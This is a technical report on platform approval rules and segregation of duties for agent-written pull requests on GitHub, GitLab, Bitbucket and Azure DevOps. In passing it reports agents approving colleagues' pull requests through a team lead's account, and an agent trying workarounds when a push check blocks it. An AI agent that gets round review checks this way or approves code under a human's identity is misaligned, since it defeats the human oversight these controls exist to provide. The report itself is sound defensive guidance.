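# Approval rules for agent-written code on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps

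## What approval rules check, and what changes when an agent writes the code

GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and Azure DevOps are code hosting platforms, services that store every version of an organization's code and control who may change it. All four can block a change until people other than its author approve it, and many organizations rely on this check so that nobody can alter a live system alone. The check depends on a correct record of who made the change. A coding agent, an AI system that takes a task in plain language and edits the code itself, complicates that record because one person asks for the change, the agent writes it, and a second person may repair it before anyone approves it.

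### From commit to merge

All four platforms host code in Git, which records a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved set of edits with a message and a note of who made it. Programmers commit to a branch, a separate line of work, to keep half-finished edits out of the version that the organization ships. That version has its own branch, often named "main", which an administrator can protect. According to Microsoft's documentation, an Azure DevOps branch with required policies can be changed only through pull requests. GitHub applies the same restriction once a repository (one project's store of code) requires reviews, according to *Available rules for rulesets*.

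A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a branch. GitLab calls it a "merge request", a term this report uses only in quotations, titles and the names of settings. A programmer uploads, or "pushes", commits to the platform and opens the pull request there. The platform shows the old and new code side by side, and colleagues comment, ask for changes or approve. Once the pull request has enough approvals and meets any other conditions, such as passing automated tests, someone presses the merge button, which adds the commits to the protected branch.

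A counting approval is one that the platform credits towards the number required for merging, and the four platforms differ mainly in which approvals they count. Atlassian's *Suggest or require checks before a merge* explains that on Bitbucket Cloud the author can approve their own pull request, but that approval doesn't count. Azure DevOps doesn't count the creator's vote either, unless an administrator allows it. An approval is stale if someone pushes more commits after it is given, because the code it covers has since changed.

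Several accounts enter the record of a pull request. The author is the account that the platform records as having opened it. Git separately stores two names in each commit: the commit author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who last applied it. These are usually the same person, but Git's *Viewing the Commit History* explains that when a core member of a project applies an outsider's patch, Git credits the outsider as author and the core member as committer. The pusher is the account that signed in to the platform and uploaded the commits, and it need not match either name. The approvers are the last to enter the record.

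### The two-person rule

Approval rules apply segregation of duties, the principle that whoever makes a change may not authorize it. The *SoD* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates this with payroll, where the person who authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. The entry also describes the two-person rule, under which any authorized user may take the first step and any other authorized user may take the second.

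For code, the first step is proposing a change and the second is approving it. A second reader catches mistakes, and the rule prevents one dishonest employee, or one thief with an employee's password, from changing the product alone. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, reserves its highest level for code in which two trusted people have agreed to every change on the protected branches. It lists better code and resistance to insiders among the benefits.

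At Miami University in Ohio, *Best Practice* (2022) requires IT department staff who use GitLab to get one approval for every pull request. The approver cannot be the pull request's author or anyone who has made commits to it. The university attributes the rule to "an ISO request" for separation of duties, under which no single user should be able to take code from a feature branch to production without "another set of eyes". Staff who cannot find an approver on their own team must find a suitable one on another development or operations team.

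The document also separates approving from merging. It recommends that the person who created the pull request merge it once a colleague has approved, because merging adds a commit in the name of whoever presses the button, and GitLab then blocks that person from later approvals. A colleague who reviewed and merged the code could no longer approve it at its next stage, despite having written none of it. Approval rules of this kind compare names in a record, so they test independence well only to the extent that the record matches who actually shaped the code, which it mostly does for human programmers.

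### Dana, Lee and Mina

Suppose Dana asks an agent to make a change. The agent works under a service account, which is used by software rather than a person. It writes the code, commits it and opens a pull request. Lee reads the code, finds a bug and pushes a fix to the same branch. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* lists this as an ordinary way to correct the work of Copilot, GitHub's own agent. Mina has not worked on the change. Dana is the requester, a role that did not exist when programmers opened pull requests for their own code.

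| Role | Source of the record | In Dana's change |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | No field common to all four platforms | Dana |
| Author | The platform, for the pull request | The agent's account or Dana, depending on the platform |
| Commit author | Git, in every commit | The agent's account for its own commits, Lee for the fix |
| Committer | Git, in every commit | The agent's account or Dana for the agent's commits, Lee for the fix |
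| Pusher | The platform, at each upload | The agent's account, then Lee |
| Approver | The platform, at each approval | Mina, and anyone else who approves |

Miami's rule clearly allows Mina to approve and forbids Lee from approving. Dana's case depends on whom the platform records as author and committer. If it names the agent's account as both, Dana has neither opened the pull request nor committed to it, so by the letter of the rule Dana's approval is enough. GitLab prevents this by recording the requester as the author, so the setting "Prevent approval by merge request creator" applies to Dana. That setting is on by default, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*. GitHub does not count the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request.

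It is fair to ask whether Dana should be excluded, since Dana did not write the code and may read it more critically than a programmer reads their own work. GitLab's *Composite identity*, a page for users, says that prompting an AI system to write code is, for compliance purposes, the same as writing it, and that the service account is a proxy for the person's intent. This is a stretch as a description of the work, since someone who typed two sentences may not understand the four hundred lines that came back. But it is a sound test of independence, because Dana would be reviewing the code against Dana's own instruction. Dana can catch the agent's errors that way, but if the instruction was mistaken or malicious, nobody else has looked at it.

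SLSA leads to nearly the same result. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes, so an agent cannot be one of the two parties. If the agent uploads the code, two humans, such as Dana and Mina, have to review it. On GitLab's reasoning, Dana is the author and Mina is the approver, so Mina's review is required there too.

Platforms record agents' commits differently, which complicates approval rules in practice. Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitLab uses a composite identity, a token that links the agent's service account to the person who started the agent. When the agent pushes commits itself, the service account is the commit author, and the human is both the committer and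 the author of the pull request, according to GitLab's developer page *Composite Identity*. GitLab says it does this because the human could otherwise approve the change. When an agent starts without a person's request, GitLab names the service account as both author and committer, so the approvers may be the only people on record.

Other agents don't use a separate account. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted 88,943 pull requests that Copilot's bot account had opened in 30 days, and cautioned that such counts miss the many that an AI system wrote but a developer submitted under their own name. The ordinary approval rule works for those pull requests because the requester is already the author, but it is harder to tell later which code an agent wrote. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found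 a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of them.

### Seven requirements for a strict policy

A policy needs seven requirements to settle the case of Dana, Lee and Mina while relying as little as possible on each platform's naming conventions.

1. The requester's approval does not count. Dana cannot approve, whichever account opened the pull request.
2. No committer's approval counts. Lee cannot approve, even if the fix was a single line.
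3. Two people approve, one of them from a named role or team, such as the security team.
4. New commits void earlier approvals. If Mina approved before Lee pushed the fix, Mina has to approve again.
5. No service account's approval counts.
6. The agent's account has no exemption, meaning a permission to merge or push without meeting the approval rules. The platforms call this a bypass.
7. A project's own administrators cannot loosen the rules.

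Excluding Dana and Lee extends Miami's rule to a person who directs the work without committing anything. Voiding old approvals keeps them from covering changes the reviewer hasn't seen. SLSA likewise applies its two-party requirement to the final revision, so edits made during the review need review too. GitHub's documentation warns that pull requests can be "hijacked" when someone adds unapproved content after approval, and it recommends dismissing stale reviews where that is a concern.

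The ban on approvals by service accounts now needs to be written down, which was hardly necessary a few years ago. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and leaving it off keeps one AI system from approving what another has written. GitHub also lets administrators add apps, as well as people, to the list of those who may bypass a ruleset (a set of rules on a branch). Keeping the agent's app off that list meets the requirement on exemptions.

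The last requirement concerns the people who manage the rules. A project administrator is often a senior programmer on the same project who also has deadlines. If administrators can switch off a rule for an afternoon, it mainly binds junior staff. Some platforms let a higher level of the organization lock the setting. In Bitbucket Data Center, for example, the administrators of a project (there, a group of repositories) can stop individual repositories from changing a merge check, according to Atlassian's *Checks for merging pull requests*. Even short lapses matter under SLSA, because an organization that claims a control for a branch must enforce it continuously. After a gap, the claim starts again from a later revision.

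The policy needs two approvals, and of the three colleagues only Mina can give one that counts. This change therefore needs four people: Dana, Lee, Mina and another colleague who has also stayed out of the code. Without Lee's fix it would still need three. A team of two cannot meet the policy, and an organization may reasonably drop or weaken parts of it. An internal wiki or a prototype, for example, may not need a security team's approval. Miami requires only one approval and no named role. For complicated pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub offers a compromise that keeps the old approvals but requires one from somebody other than the last person to push.

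SLSA lets an organization grant a "trusted robot" a standing exception to a policy. One of its examples is Dependabot, a bot that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. But a trusted robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person can influence its identity or code. An agent that carries out whatever Dana types fits that description badly, so Dependabot is a weaker precedent for exempting it than it looks. If a small team has to drop some approval rules, the last to go should be those that stop the requester and service accounts from approving. Where one approval is enough, these rules guarantee that a person other than Dana has agreed to the change.

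### The platforms and their editions

Each of the four names covers more than one product or plan, and an answer for one edition may be wrong for another. GitHub's hosted service has plans from Free to Enterprise Cloud. GitLab has three tiers, Free, Premium and Ultimate, and its approval settings require Premium or Ultimate. Customers can use GitLab as a shared service (GitLab.com), as a separate installation that GitLab hosts for them (Dedicated) or as software they run themselves (Self-Managed). Atlassian hosts Bitbucket Cloud, while customers host Bitbucket Data Center, and the two have different merge checks. Most of Atlassian's Data Center products reach their end of life on March 28, 2029, but Atlassian's *Data Center End of Life* exempts Bitbucket. Microsoft splits Azure DevOps into Services, which it hosts in its own cloud, and Server, which runs on the customer's premises. Server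 can get features later than Services, as with those in the release candidate that Microsoft published on October 27, 2026.

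## Keeping the author and the requester from approving

A rule against self-approval blocks approval by whoever the platform records as the pull request's author. When an agent opens the pull request, the recorded author can be the agent or the requester, depending on the platform and on whose credentials the agent uses. An administrator has to find out which before choosing a setting. If the agent is recorded as the author, the requester's approval counts unless the platform has a separate rule for requesters.

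### Whose name the pull request carries

To address this problem, GitLab (2025) introduced a credential called composite identity for an integration with Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. GitLab listed "Who is the author of this merge request?" among the questions that agents had made hard to answer.

The composite token, which the agent presents in place of a password, belongs to the agent's service account. Scopes normally limit what a token can do, but one of this token's scopes identifies the person who started the agent. If Dana, whose user number is 123, starts the agent, that scope is `user:123`. GitLab checks both accounts on every request and refuses the request unless both have access. The agent therefore cannot open a project that Dana cannot open, and it cannot read a confidential issue that its own account cannot read, even if Dana can. When the two accounts have different roles,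 the more restrictive role applies. The service account has the Developer role, so an agent started by a Maintainer still works with a Developer's permissions.

This double check controls access, and it would work equally well if GitLab named the service account as the pull request's author. GitLab does credit the service account with most of what an agent does with the token. But when the service account sends the request to open a pull request, GitLab names the human who started the agent as author, to keep the ban on self-approval effective. From GitLab 19.3, the audit log still shows the agent's involvement by listing the service account as acting "on behalf of" Dana.

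GitLab's user documentation now calls the human the "primary author" and the service account the "secondary author". In 2025 it used the labels the other way round, so someone reading an older guide could think the author rule excludes the agent rather than the person.

Composite identity requires GitLab Premium or Ultimate. It covers agents that run on GitLab's runners (the machines that carry out automated jobs), including those from other vendors. A company that builds its own integration has to configure the double token itself, partly in code, because GitLab's web forms lack the necessary options. If it gives the agent an ordinary service account token instead, GitLab has no person to name as the author, so it names the service account.

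The same happens with scheduled automations, which GitLab exempts because no person starts them. They run under a dedicated service account and are limited only by that account's role. The author rule does not stop the person who wrote the schedule and its instructions from approving the result. Requiring approval from a group that excludes this person ensures that someone else must also approve it.

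On GitHub, Copilot is the author of the pull requests it opens, and a separate rule covers the person who requested the work. For other vendors' agents, the author depends on how the agent connects. GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* describes a public preview in which people assign work to Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex from within GitHub. Enabling either agent installs a GitHub App, which has its own identity, separate from any person's account. A company can also build its own app or register an ordinary user account for a bot. When an agent opens a pull request under one of these identities, the app or bot account is the author. If Claude instead runs on a developer's laptop and opens a pull request with the developer's own token, the developer is the author.

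*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) documents this use of personal accounts at Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers. Manji, the technical lead, ran many sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code through a personal GitHub login, and no agent at the company had its own account. Manji links 657 of the 786 pull requests the company merged between July and October 2026 to agents, but only 229 of them carried an explicit marker such as a co-author line. The other 428 showed only the lead's name. Manji had saved transcripts for 342 such pull requests, and they showed that an agent had opened 330. An administrator therefore has to look at the author field of a few recent pull requests, because the brand of agent a team uses isn't enough to tell whose account it works through.

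In Azure DevOps, the "requestor" is the pull request's author, meaning whoever created it, so Dana may not be the requestor even though she requested the change. An agent might create the pull request as a service principal (an identity that Microsoft's directory issues to software) or as a build identity (the account under which automated builds run). The software is then the requestor, and Dana is an ordinary reviewer whose vote counts. Microsoft's page on branch policies mentions neither kind of account, so this conclusion rests on the wording alone and is worth checking with a test pull request.

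Some Azure DevOps customers plan their work in Azure Boards, its planning tool, but keep their code on GitHub. Microsoft (2025) announced a way for them to send that work to Copilot. The resulting pull requests are on GitHub, so GitHub's rules apply.

Bitbucket Cloud has no service accounts. Atlassian's *Support for service or bot accounts in Bitbucket Cloud* suggests signing up an ordinary user and letting the software use that account. The account the software signs in with becomes the author of any pull request it opens. In *How can I create a new pull request with author?*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, a user who wanted to name someone else as author learned that the software first needs that person's consent through the OAuth 2.0 standard. Atlassian's *Bitbucket pull request creation API should have an option*, a feature request for Bitbucket Server, the older self-hosted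 product, describes the same behaviour in a build robot that owned every pull request it opened for somebody else.

It is less clear whose name appears when an agent uses a Bitbucket Cloud access token, which a team can create for a repository or a workspace. It is also unclear for Rovo Dev, Atlassian's own coding agent. Atlassian published a developer's description of starting Rovo Dev from a work item in Jira, Atlassian's planning tool, letting it push a draft pull request, and reviewing the code on Bitbucket.

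When a user asks a Rovo agent to change a field in Jira, the history shows the user making the change and doesn't mention the agent, according to Atlassian's *Rovo needs a dedicated system identity so audit logs reflect agent-initiated changes*. If Rovo Dev works the same way on Bitbucket, Dana is the author and the author rule excludes Dana. This is an inference from a different product, and checking the author field of one Rovo Dev pull request would settle it.

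### Setting the author rule

GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* states that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. This rule needs no setting. When Copilot is the author, the rule excludes only Copilot, so GitHub separately does not count the requester's approval. Copilot's agent comes with every paid Copilot plan but does not work in repositories owned by managed user accounts, which an employer controls.

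GitHub has changed its description of this rule. In 2025, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that people who started a pull request by assigning an issue to Copilot "won't be able to approve" it. Under GitHub's later wording, the requester can approve the pull request, but the approval does not count. The later wording also covers anyone who asks Copilot to create a pull request, whether or not the work began with an issue.

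GitHub has not updated every page. *Approving a pull request with required reviews* still states that the requester cannot approve at all, as does Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. The GitHub page probably predates the current rule, because it also states that Copilot's own reviews don't count and omits the option GitHub announced in September 2026. Somebody else has to approve under either version. The difference matters to anyone who audits a repository by counting approvals, since a pull request can now show an approval from the requester that GitHub did not count.

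GitHub says that Claude and Codex, when run inside GitHub, are subject to the same "protections, mitigations, and limitations" as Copilot. That may include the rule on requesters, but GitHub's page does not mention approvals. An administrator can check by having the requester approve the agent's pull request in a test repository that requires one approval, then seeing whether GitHub still blocks the merge. With a company's own app or bot user, GitHub identifies only the software's account, so it treats Dana as an ordinary reviewer.

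On GitLab, the setting "Prevent approval by merge request creator", which is on by default, works with composite identity to stop Dana from approving the work of any agent that Dana starts on GitLab's runners. The author can still override this setting by editing the approval rules of an individual merge request, unless "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests" is also on.

Azure DevOps has two checkboxes labeled "Allow requestors to approve their own changes", and each affects only its own policy. One belongs to the policy "Require a minimum number of reviewers". The other belongs to "Automatically included reviewers", which adds named people or groups to a pull request and can make their approval compulsory. Microsoft introduced the restriction on self-approval for included reviewers in 2019, with its *Sprint 156 Update*.

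In Microsoft's example, a pull request needs one reviewer under the minimum policy and also needs its author, or the author's team, as an included reviewer. The administrator has ticked the box that allows authors to approve their own changes for the included-reviewers policy, but not for the minimum policy. The author's approval therefore counts only toward the included-reviewers policy, and the author cannot complete the pull request alone. Under a strict policy, the administrator leaves both boxes clear.

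Administrators who use Microsoft's command-line tool for Azure DevOps Services should check the `--creator-vote-counts` parameter, because Microsoft's sample command sets it to true. The commands for included reviewers have no matching parameter, so administrators should check that setting in the web portal.

For Bitbucket Cloud, Atlassian says that the author's own approval does not count toward the "Minimum number of approvals" check, but does not say the same about "Minimum number of approvals from default reviewers". A team that relies on default reviewers should therefore turn on the general minimum too. Bitbucket can block a merge over an unmet check only on the Premium plan. On other plans, it warns people but still lets them merge.

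All these settings except GitHub's rule on Copilot depend on the recorded author. The table shows whether Dana can approve the change, assuming the administrator has kept or chosen the strict settings.

| How the agent works | Recorded author | Does Dana's approval count? |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab agent with composite identity (Premium, Ultimate) | Dana | No |
| GitLab scheduled automation, or an ordinary service account token | Service account | Yes |
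| Copilot on GitHub | Copilot | No |
| Claude or Codex inside GitHub (public preview) | The vendor's app | Unclear, possibly not |
| A company's own app or bot user on GitHub | The app or bot user | Yes |
| Service principal or build identity on Azure DevOps | Probably the software's account | Probably |
| Bot user on Bitbucket Cloud | The bot user | Yes |
| Any agent that uses Dana's own account | Dana | No |

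Where Dana's approval counts and the platform requires only one, Dana can ask for a change and then approve it with no other person involved. Requiring two approvals ensures that at least one other person approves the change, provided that no service account can supply an approval. An organization that wants two independent approvals on these platforms has to require three, since Dana's may be one of them.

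If the agent uses Dana's account, the author rule immediately bars Dana from approving the agent's pull requests, but the agent can also approve other pull requests as Dana. Both happened at Bashi AI, where the lead's agents used the lead's account. Between October 3 and the end of Manji's study on October 16, the company merged 263 pull requests. The lead's agents had opened 185 of them, and an engineer's account had approved each of those. Another 71 came from engineers' accounts, and their only approvals were ones that an agent had submitted through the lead's account.

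Manji plans to give the agents their own identities, which would make the record more accurate. On GitHub, this would also remove the lead's name from the author field, so the lead could approve work done by their own agents. A team that makes this change should raise the required number of approvals at the same time.

### How often requesters review and merge agents' work

Several 2026 studies measure what people do with their agents' pull requests, mostly in public GitHub projects. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 6,618 from human developers. The account that submitted the pull request also merged it for 77.51% of the agents' merged pull requests and 57.63% of the humans'. The researchers say this may threaten independent oversight and suggest that projects require third-party approval.

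That figure is weaker evidence of self-approval than it appears. Developers who merge their own pull requests after a colleague has approved them break no rule, and Miami University recommends the practice. The account that submitted the pull request also may not belong to the requester. Codex produced about two thirds of the agents' pull requests in this sample, and it is one of the agents whose human operator usually controls merging, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how agents fix slow software.

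*Merged, Not Measured* compared agents' and humans' pull requests in the same repositories. Third parties approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged 95% of the approved agent pull requests and 96% of the approved human ones. When no third party had approved, 61% of the human pull requests were still merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. In Airbyte's repository, human authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests, while only 8 of 97 unapproved agent pull requests were merged.

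This seems to contradict the high rate of self-merging that Yoshioka and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is the type of account the agent uses. An agent that works in a developer's name shares that developer's right to merge, while an agent with its own bot account usually has to wait for a person. Merge records also don't reliably show who made the decision. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) examined merges by bot accounts and found that a human had finished reviewing the change first in 33 cases, or 61%.

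*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,000 public repositories that contained both agents' and humans' pull requests, and retrieved 2,860 of them. For each project, the study identified who took part in reviewing the merged pull requests. It then averaged the results across projects so that the largest did not dominate.

| Who reviewed the merged pull request | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests |
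|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The meaning of these numbers depends on whether the requester counts as an author. If so, 25.4% of the agents' pull requests had an independent human review, roughly half the 48.0% for humans' pull requests. If the agent is the author and the requester counts as a reviewer, the agents' share rises to 65.5%, above the humans'. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. Their data record participation in a discussion, which is not the same as approval, but anyone writing an approval rule has to choose between the same two readings.

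### Should the requester's approval count?

The best argument for letting Dana approve is that excluding requesters would discount much of the review that agents' work receives. The table shows that in an average project, the requester was the only human reviewer for two in five of the agents' pull requests. People have also become more careful. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human work.

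Dana may also be the best reader available, because Dana knows what the change was for. When Manji asked Bashi AI's two engineers when their reviews had mattered, both described testing the code against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. The requester is well placed to do that. One of the engineers also admitted to usually reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". A colleague who only skims the change is independent, but may catch less than Dana would by reading it carefully.

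Barring authors from approving their own pull requests can hold up small teams. In GitLab's *Advise that Approvers cannot approve their own Merge Requests*, a user pointed out that a pull request can wait indefinitely if its author is the only person available to approve it. A team of two can satisfy a rule that requires one approval, but each member then depends on the other. A pull request can't be approved while the other member is on holiday, or if that member has pushed a fix to it and the team also bars committers from approving.

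Segregation of duties addresses a different danger, that Dana's instruction is itself mistaken or malicious. Dana's second look offers no protection against that, however thorough it is. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, advises repositories to prohibit people from approving their own pull requests, because unreviewed and insecure code could otherwise reach production. GitLab extends that reasoning to requesters, treating a prompt as equivalent to writing the code.

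GitLab also cites compliance, naming four frameworks that it says typically forbid one person to write a change and approve it for production. One of them is SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect customers' data. According to Manji, who was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, the relevant criterion expects a company to authorize, test and approve changes in a controlled way but does not prescribe review by two people. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by a second account as its evidence.

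Manji's reading is the more specific of the two, and SOC 2 by itself may not rule out approval by the requester. But if a company has told its auditor that a second person approves every change, Dana's approval of a change Dana requested is not evidence that a second person did.

The reply is the stronger argument when the rule's purpose is control. Most of the case for counting the requester's approval is a case for having Dana read the code, which Dana can still do under a rule that discounts that approval. GitHub's treatment of Copilot's pull requests is a good model, because Dana can review and approve publicly while the merge still waits for someone else. The drawback is delay, which affects small teams most. They can reduce it by requiring only one approval from anyone but Dana, and by keeping a written emergency procedure for days when nobody else is available. Manji expects an auditor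 to treat approval given afterward under a recorded procedure differently from no approval.

GitLab's argument still has a weakness. If prompting is writing, the author should be whoever wrote the prompt, but GitLab records whoever started the agent. Suppose Mina writes a detailed issue and Dana only assigns it to the agent. GitLab stops Dana from approving the result, as does GitHub if the agent is Copilot, but Mina can approve it even though the agent followed her instructions. A reviewer who asks Copilot for revisions in a comment can also approve the result, because GitHub's rule applies to the person who asked for the pull request. Requiring two approvals ensures that at least one person besides Mina approves the change.

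## Keeping people who changed the code from approving it

Lee found a bug in the agent's code and pushed a fix, so Lee's approval would partly cover Lee's own work. The author rule doesn't prevent that, because Lee did not open the pull request. The platforms have three kinds of rule for people in Lee's position, and the settings have such similar names that an administrator can easily turn on the wrong one.

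A committer rule ignores approvals from anyone who has committed to the pull request. A latest-pusher rule ignores approval only from the account that pushed most recently, so Lee becomes eligible again as soon as another account pushes. Voiding stale approvals doesn't exclude anyone, because the same people, including Lee, can approve the new version. GitLab has a committer rule, while GitHub and Azure DevOps have latest-pusher rules. Bitbucket has neither, but all four can void stale approvals.

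### Barring every committer

GitLab's committer rule is a checkbox labeled "Prevent approvals by users who add commits". Unlike the author rule, it is off by default, so a reviewer can push a fix to a pull request and then approve it unless the team has changed the setting.

To apply the rule, GitLab collects the committer's email address from each commit in the pull request, as GitLab's *Feature flag* describes, and removes the matching accounts from the list of eligible approvers. It normally ignores the commit author. This makes no difference for Lee's fix, because Lee is named as both author and committer, but it determines who can approve an agent's commits.

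When an agent pushes commits for Dana, GitLab makes her the committer and the service account only the author. GitLab says it does this because of the email match. If the service account were both author and committer, the filter would remove the service account and leave Dana eligible to approve.

The author rule already stops Dana from approving her own pull request, so the committer field is only a backup there. It matters more when an agent works on someone else's pull request. If Lee opens a pull request and Dana asks an agent to add tests to it, the author rule applies to Lee, and only the committer rule stops Dana from approving. GitLab therefore treats a reviewer who has an agent write a fix the same as one who writes it by hand.

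The rule works only if the email addresses on commits are accurate, and Git takes the committer's address from the settings of the computer that makes the commit. GitLab's push rule "Reject unverified users" guards against wrong addresses by checking the address against the account that pushes. This push rule initially interfered with agents, because their service account pushes commits that carry a person's name. *Add composite identity checks for commit*, a pull request to GitLab's own code, makes GitLab compare the commit with the human linked to the service account. According to its test instructions, the agent struggles to push and tries workarounds without the change.

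When someone makes a commit in GitLab's web interface, GitLab creates it on their behalf. If an administrator has turned on signing for these commits, GitLab signs each one with its own key and may name itself as the committer. The filter then uses the commit author's email instead. In GitLab's example, one user applies a code suggestion that another user wrote in a review. The user who applied it becomes the commit author, GitLab becomes the committer, and the reviewer appears only as a co-author.

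By that description, the fallback bars the person who clicked the button from approving the change but still lets the reviewer approve code they wrote. Few people would mind this for a one-word correction, but for longer suggestions, requiring a second approval ensures that someone other than the reviewer agrees.

GitLab also signs commits that software makes through its API. It does not specify whether the author of an agent's signed API commit is the service account or the person who started the agent. If it is the service account, the fallback does not cover that person. The author rule still covers Dana on her own pull request, but on a colleague's pull request a second approval is again the safeguard. An administrator can check the author field of one such commit to find out.

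### What a rebase does to the record

A rebase rewrites a branch's commits so that they start from a newer version of the target branch. The edits can stay the same, but every commit is new, and the person who ran the rebase becomes the committer of all of them. GitLab warns that earlier committers might then be able to approve.

The rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. If Mina rebases the branch to help the team, Mina's address replaces Lee's in the committer field of Lee's fix. Mina, who has written nothing, can no longer approve, and Lee can. Composite identity doesn't solve this. When a service account rebases a pull request through the API for Dana, GitLab records Dana as the committer of the rebased commits. This prevents Dana from approving, but it also removes Lee's address, so Lee can still approve.

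GitLab acknowledges the problem in *Introduce option to prevent approvals by commit authors*, which singles out the case where a service account rebases code and the original authors can then approve their own work. It recommends a new setting to exclude commit authors, which could be used only alongside the committer rule. The alternative was to extend the existing setting to cover authors as well as committers, but that would change the behavior of every project that already uses it and might be too restrictive for some.

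Users have wanted for years to stop people from approving code they changed. In GitLab's *Add option to prevent merge request approval by users who authored any*, a user described how this can happen through cherry-picking, which copies existing commits onto another branch. Someone who copies a colleague's commits and opens a merge request becomes both the author of the merge request and the committer of the copied commits. The colleague can then approve the merge request, even after writing every line in it.

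A rule against approval by commit authors would suit agent-written changes well, because a rebase normally leaves the author field unchanged. Lee, who wrote the fix, would still be excluded. The committer rule would still be needed, because the service account is the author of the agent's own commits and Dana appears only as committer. GitLab's current approval settings don't include an author rule. Until they do, the remedy is to require a second approval, or an approval from a group whose members don't work on the code.

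Merge commits, which join one branch to another, are a borderline case because somebody who merges the latest "main" into the agent's branch adds a commit without necessarily writing anything. GitLab 16.3 introduced a feature flag (a switch for optional behavior) that includes merge commits in the committer check. Miami University advises the creator to press the merge button, on the assumption that such commits count, so an organization that copies this advice should check how its own installation treats them.

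### Barring only the latest pusher

GitHub and Azure DevOps can exclude the account that pushed the latest changes, but neither has a setting that excludes every committer. This avoids the problem with email addresses because the check uses the account that signed in to push, regardless of what the commits contain.

GitHub's "Require approval of the most recent reviewable push" setting requires an approval from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub says earlier reviewers can meet the requirement by approving again after that push. Azure DevOps has "Prohibit the most recent pusher from approving their own changes", which Microsoft recommends for enforcing segregation of duties. When it is on, the latest pusher's vote doesn't count, even if the administrator lets authors approve their own work. Otherwise, anyone who may push to the branch can both add commits and vote.

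GitHub's setting requires a new approval after the latest push, whereas the Azure DevOps setting only stops the person who pushed last from approving. If Mina approves on Azure DevOps and Lee then pushes a fix, Mina's vote still stands, and the pull request can merge with a fix that only Lee has read. The options for votes on new pushes, described below, prevent this.

A latest-pusher rule works better among human programmers than it may seem. Suppose Dana writes the code by hand, Lee pushes a fix, Dana pushes again and Lee approves. Lee has reviewed Dana's code, and Dana had reason to read Lee's fix when building on it. If an agent makes the last push instead, the rule excludes only the agent's account, which should not be approving anything anyway. Lee can still approve, even though no other person may have read Lee's fix.

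The co-author line that names Dana in Copilot's commits probably doesn't keep Dana from approving them. GitHub bases the push rule on who pushed, and it doesn't mention any effect of the line on approvals. The line does let an auditor reconstruct events later, as do the signature and the link to a session log that GitHub's *Application card* describes.

In 2025, the final push to a Copilot pull request needed one more approval than the repository normally required if the repository used the most-recent-push setting, according to GitHub's *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, a partly translated page from Copilot's preview period. A repository that normally required one approval would have needed two. The person who had started the pull request could not give any of these approvals, but someone else who had asked Copilot for the latest change could.

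Requiring an extra approval looks like a remedy for the problem an agent causes as last pusher, since it makes up for the human whom the rule no longer excludes. The requirement probably no longer applies. GitHub dropped it from a later version of the page, while still explaining there that the requester's approval doesn't count, and the current page omits it too. If the requirement were still in force, GitHub would have good reason to mention it, because users would not otherwise understand why it blocked their merges.

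The lack of any mention is still weaker evidence than an announcement. A team can check in a test repository that has the setting on and requires one approval. Someone asks Copilot for a change, and one colleague who wasn't involved approves it. If the merge button becomes available, the extra approval is no longer required. Whatever the result, an organization that wants two approvals should set the required number to two.

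### Approval on every iteration

Azure DevOps also has an option that comes closer to a committer rule. It calls each pushed version of a pull request an iteration, and two of its settings require approval of the latest one. One of these is "Require at least one approval on the last iteration".

Despite its name, "Require at least one approval on every iteration" does not require anyone to approve after each push. It also requires a vote on the latest iteration, but a person's approval does not cover earlier iterations that they pushed themselves and nobody has approved. If Lee pushed the fix, the agent pushed again and Lee then approved, Lee's vote would not cover the fix, so someone else would also have to approve the latest iteration. Mina's vote alone would be enough, because she pushed none of the earlier iterations.

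If Mina approved Lee's fix before the agent's last push, Lee's approval of the final version could be enough. This is more lenient than GitLab's rule, which bars Lee from approving for the life of the pull request (rebases aside), but arguably more precise. The control is meant to prevent anyone's change from being merged on their own approval alone, and here Mina has approved Lee's change and Lee is approving the agent's.

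The option doesn't stop the person who requested the agent's work from approving it. It tracks who pushed, so if the agent pushes from its own account, the requester, Dana, can cover every iteration with her vote. The setting is available in Azure DevOps Services and, for self-hosted installations, in Azure DevOps Server 2022.1 and later.

### Bitbucket's missing rule

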